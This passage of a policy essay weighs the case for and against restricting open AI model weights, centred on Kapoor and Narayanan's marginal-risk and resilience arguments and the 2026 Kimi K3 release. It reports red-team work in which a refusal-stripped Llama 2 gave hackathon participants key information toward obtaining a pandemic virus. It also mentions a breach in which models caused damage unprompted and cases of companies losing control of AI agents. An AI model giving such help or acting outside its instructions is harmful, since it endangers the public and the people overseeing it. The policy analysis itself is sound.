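The test can miss small increases in risk that accumulate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten open models are released in turn and each makes possible five more incidents a year than the last. Each release looks minor, but by the tenth there are 50 more incidents a year. The letter to NIST is open to this objection because Kapoor and his co-authors defined marginal risk as the risk "over and above" that of existing technology and models already released, which makes each release part of the baseline for the next.

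They recommended updating the assessments regularly as developers release more capable open models. This keeps each comparison current but doesn't give the total. An analyst could find the total by also comparing each new model with a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2022. The 2024 framework permits this because it allows more than one baseline. The NTIA's reason for a moving baseline is that a restriction can do little about weights people already have. That reason applies to a near-copy of an existing model, but not to a model that adds five incidents of its own.

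Critics also object that the test puts the burden of proof on people who want caution. Like the NTIA, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that proof can arrive too late, and it adds that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues would partly agree, since they say that missing evidence does not refute a study. But they advise policymakers to consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the marginal risk is significant. Until then, developers are free to release model weights, which they cannot later recall.

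The burden is heavier if the evidence is hard to produce. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that trials comparing people with and without AI measure marginal risk directly, but it calls the wider system of evaluations "methodologically immature" and often opaque. The laboratory trial above took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, when developers had already released newer models. Policymakers who wait for such trials will usually be working with results for the previous generation of models.

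Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that the framework also leaves things out. It doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet. In a footnote they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems seize control, so the test is of little use to anyone worried mainly about loss of control. It doesn't cover accidents either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of highly advanced AI, raised a similar gap in NIST's draft guidelines. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but asked for future guidance on accidents and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. This gap matters because, in the Hugging Face breach, the models did real damage although nobody had asked them to attack the company.

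Finally, Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not sufficient for deciding whether to release a model, because it has no method for weighing marginal risks against marginal benefits, or for counting what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. The second draft of NIST's guidelines gave fuller advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that publishing the weights of some models might enable severe misuse, while keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

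## The case for restricting weights and Kapoor's replies

Researchers who want limits on open weights rarely object to open release in general. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI. But they thought the risks of some highly capable models in the near future could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not publish the weights of those models, at least not at first.

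### Why some researchers want limits

Supporters of restricting weights worry that nobody can undo a release and that users can easily remove the safeguards. In *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models...*, a paper on access to pandemic agents, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested the second point. They held a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus by asking two versions of Llama 2 openly malicious questions. The standard version usually refused, but a version fine-tuned to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that future open models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

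This is the biology study that Kapoor and colleagues rated incomplete because it made no comparison with the internet. It is much better evidence that safeguards can be removed than that removing them would lead to pandemics.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites work in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the damage. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

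The last part of the case for restricting weights is that a severe enough harm can outweigh the benefits of release even if it is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model brings benefits worth $10 billion, but someone might use it to start a pandemic costing $10 trillion. On average, the release does more harm than good if it raises the chance of that pandemic by more than one in a thousand. No laboratory trial could detect so small a change, so people who reason this way don't want to wait for proof.

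Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record or precise model of AI catastrophes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is therefore a guess, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

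They are right about the numbers. But leaving weights unrestricted also depends on a guess that the added chance of disaster is small enough to accept.

### Thresholds, staged release and testing

None of these researchers asks for a ban on all open weights. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, came closest in its reply to the 2024 consultation. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and preventing the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available. Models below that threshold would remain unrestricted.

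Staged release is a milder option, in which the developer starts with a few users and widens access as it learns how people use the model. Under the scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, most models could still be fully open and nobody would have to withdraw existing ones. If a model crossed a safety threshold but was useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives vetted scientists access to health data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights.

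Weights shared only with vetted users can still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. The sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers lose much of what they want from open weights.

Testing before release restricts a model only if someone acts on the results. The three researchers complain that each company now decides alone how to act. Anthropic had warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1 model, which in July 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers admit that these benchmarks don't measure dangerous abilities, so R1 may have been the safer model. They want government AI safety institutes to work out common thresholds, which leaves the hardest question, where to set them, unanswered for now. They also accept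 that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would then go without them.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay uses "nonproliferation" for policies that try to reduce risk by limiting who can obtain a capability, including chip export controls, licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. They expect this approach to fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licences, and foreign governments can afford to train their own models. Enforcing the limits would take unprecedented international cooperation and increasingly harsh measures.

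They also think nonproliferation would be dangerous if it worked. With fewer models in use, the monoculture the 2024 letter warned of would get worse, and attackers could exploit it as worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single leak of weights could undo the protection, and governments might have neglected other defences by then.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm from any source. They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three of the groups, which include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, should help however AI develops. Open model releases belong to the fourth group because they would promote competition and spread defensive tools but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing this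 group "cautiously" and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

That is more guarded than the 2024 letter's request not to restrict open models. The essay lists the release of an open-weight model among the possible shocks that resilience must absorb.

The two authors don't expect a compromise to work, because containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI. They worry more about people using AI for their own ends, including terrorism, cyberwarfare and business practices that deepen inequality. They think the defence against those dangers is to spread power out. So someone's view on restricting weights depends heavily on which of these dangers they expect.

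One of their examples of nonproliferation fits poorly with support for open weights. They include techniques that make a model "forget" dual-use knowledge, and they say that nonproliferation measures reduce resilience, "with limited exceptions". But the researchers in Brussels see such techniques as a promising way to publish more capable models safely. If the techniques worked, they would remove one reason for keeping weights private. The essay doesn't make clear whether these techniques could be one of the exceptions.

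### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not their view of its risks. By their account, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He argued that this requires "extraordinary" regulation to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

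They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, with three marks. An extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, aimed at harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. It restricts those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse. It also bypasses normal government, for example through emergency powers. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

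Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons as an example of how much effort such measures take. Controlling these weapons has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI and expect rivals to match the leading models within months.

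Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, since training a leading model takes many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan call US export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree. But they don't think the controls keep dangerous capabilities from the public, which can download open-weight models or pay to use closed ones. They argue that a serious attempt to do so would have to limit both, which would require licences giving the government lasting authority over which models companies may release. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, including whether every new model would need approval and whether AI researchers could still move to another country.

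This argument is strongest against people who set no limit in advance, and Thompson apparently set none. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that he was vague about the measures he wanted and that they inferred what enforcement would involve. They make a good case that strict nonproliferation would have serious drawbacks, but that doesn't show that Thompson wants it or that a narrow threshold with a stated limit would lead to it.

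They also cite the US government's attempts to control encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode is good evidence that officials can overrate the danger of software and that controls on it are hard to maintain. But encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas a model that can break into computers is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

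Fuzzers, which feed unexpected input to other software until it breaks, are a closer comparison. For years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. They are free to download, and defenders adopted them widely. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need stricter treatment when society has already adapted to tools like these. They admit that earlier changes in cybersecurity were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites, and that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The comparison has also weakened since Mythos, because a fuzzer only finds flaws and a person still has to exploit them.

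For biological attacks, they want barriers at later stages, when someone needs materials, equipment and practical skill. One is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which check whether an order could help someone build a dangerous organism. Kapoor signed a 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Screening protects people whether the customer learned from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

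By Kapoor's own criteria, though, such a law would be somewhat extraordinary. It would act before anyone had demonstrated the harm, and it would burden companies that had done nothing wrong. It would meet every criterion except the third, assuming a legislature passed it in the usual way. The criteria therefore don't fully explain why he supports this restriction but opposes restrictions on weights. The better explanation is that screening guards against attacks from any source and leaves everyone free to use the model.

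### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text models, at roughly 40% lower cost.

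The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on what one measures, and these results made it look very small. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Mozilla's four-month estimate for September 2026 concerned general capability. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open models still trailed but that the gap had shrunk during the year, according to a report in *Import AI 465* by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026).

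In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, the AI policy publication Transformer pointed out that Moonshot itself did not place K3 at the frontier. Transformer argued that K3 therefore probably lacked the dangerous hacking abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that publishing its weights made sense. A model can match the leaders at building web pages and still be well behind them at hacking, and hacking ability matters more in a decision about publishing weights.

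The release also started a dispute in Washington. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes a possible government restriction or ban on such models, and reports that closed developers had asked the government to act against open releases linked to unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's output). David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls" driven by fear and by companies seeking favourable rules.

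More than 200 organisations then signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They conceded that open weights carry real risks, but opposed "premature restrictions" and argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

Kapoor had made similar arguments, but the letter isn't evidence of his view on K3 or on a ban. All the signatories are organisations, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mozilla, where he has been a senior fellow. Many of the others sell open models or services built on them. The signatories asked for shared training resources and computing power for start-ups, while Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise protecting hospitals, schools and power grids.

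Moonshot went ahead. Willison (2026) noted in *27th July 2026* that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter by that date. Chinese open-weight models still dominated OpenRouter's list of most-used models in August, so the threatened ban had evidently not cut off its customers by then.

A ban would have been a weak defence against misuse in any case. The US government could stop American companies from using K3, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights or a criminal abroad from downloading them. Hosting companies might be a better point of control. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took up half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, which could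 watch for abuse. A foreign state or a well-funded criminal group could still run it privately.

The dispute was partly about who should hold power over AI. Scientific American reported that Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". A month earlier, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) had warned that export controls and restricted releases would concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan are closer to the Stimson Center's view.

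### What a few months are worth

If an open model matches a dangerous closed one after four months, the value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. A browser maker with early access to the closed model can find and fix many flaws. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff may take far longer just to install the fixes. New laws on DNA orders could easily take years.

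Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the short delay that governments should put resilience first. That follows if the two approaches compete for money and attention, as the Stimson Center fears they do. If they don't compete, governments have reason to want the delay as well, because resilience is slow to build. The delay also recurs with each new generation of models, and it exists only because the leading companies keep their weights private.

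Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, saying that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also consider voluntary testing before release fairly modest as extraordinary measures go, and think it could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. But they oppose making limits on access the main defence, which would require licensing to enforce. Supporters of staged release want a similar pause, but would make it a condition of publishing the weights.

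The reply is weakest in its reliance on governments. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and officials to warn thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well and that its record so far is underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. They think this explains the appeal of nonproliferation, which a president can begin alone and which puts the burden on the companies that create the risk.

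They answer that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking, because other technologies will raise the same problems. That may be right over decades, but it doesn't protect hospitals in the near term. Realistically, governments must choose between restrictions that some people will evade and defences that will arrive late. Still, poor government is also a reason to distrust licensing, since officials who can't organise hospital security may be no better at judging which models are safe to publish.

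California's law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety problems to the state. On 27 October 2026, Kapoor testified on "AI capabilities and safety" before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which was reviewing the law's results. In *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Leathley (2026) reported that legislators asked about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, and promised a package of new bills for the next session. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told the governor that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. That power could stop a release before any harm occurred, but the government would first have to convince a judge.
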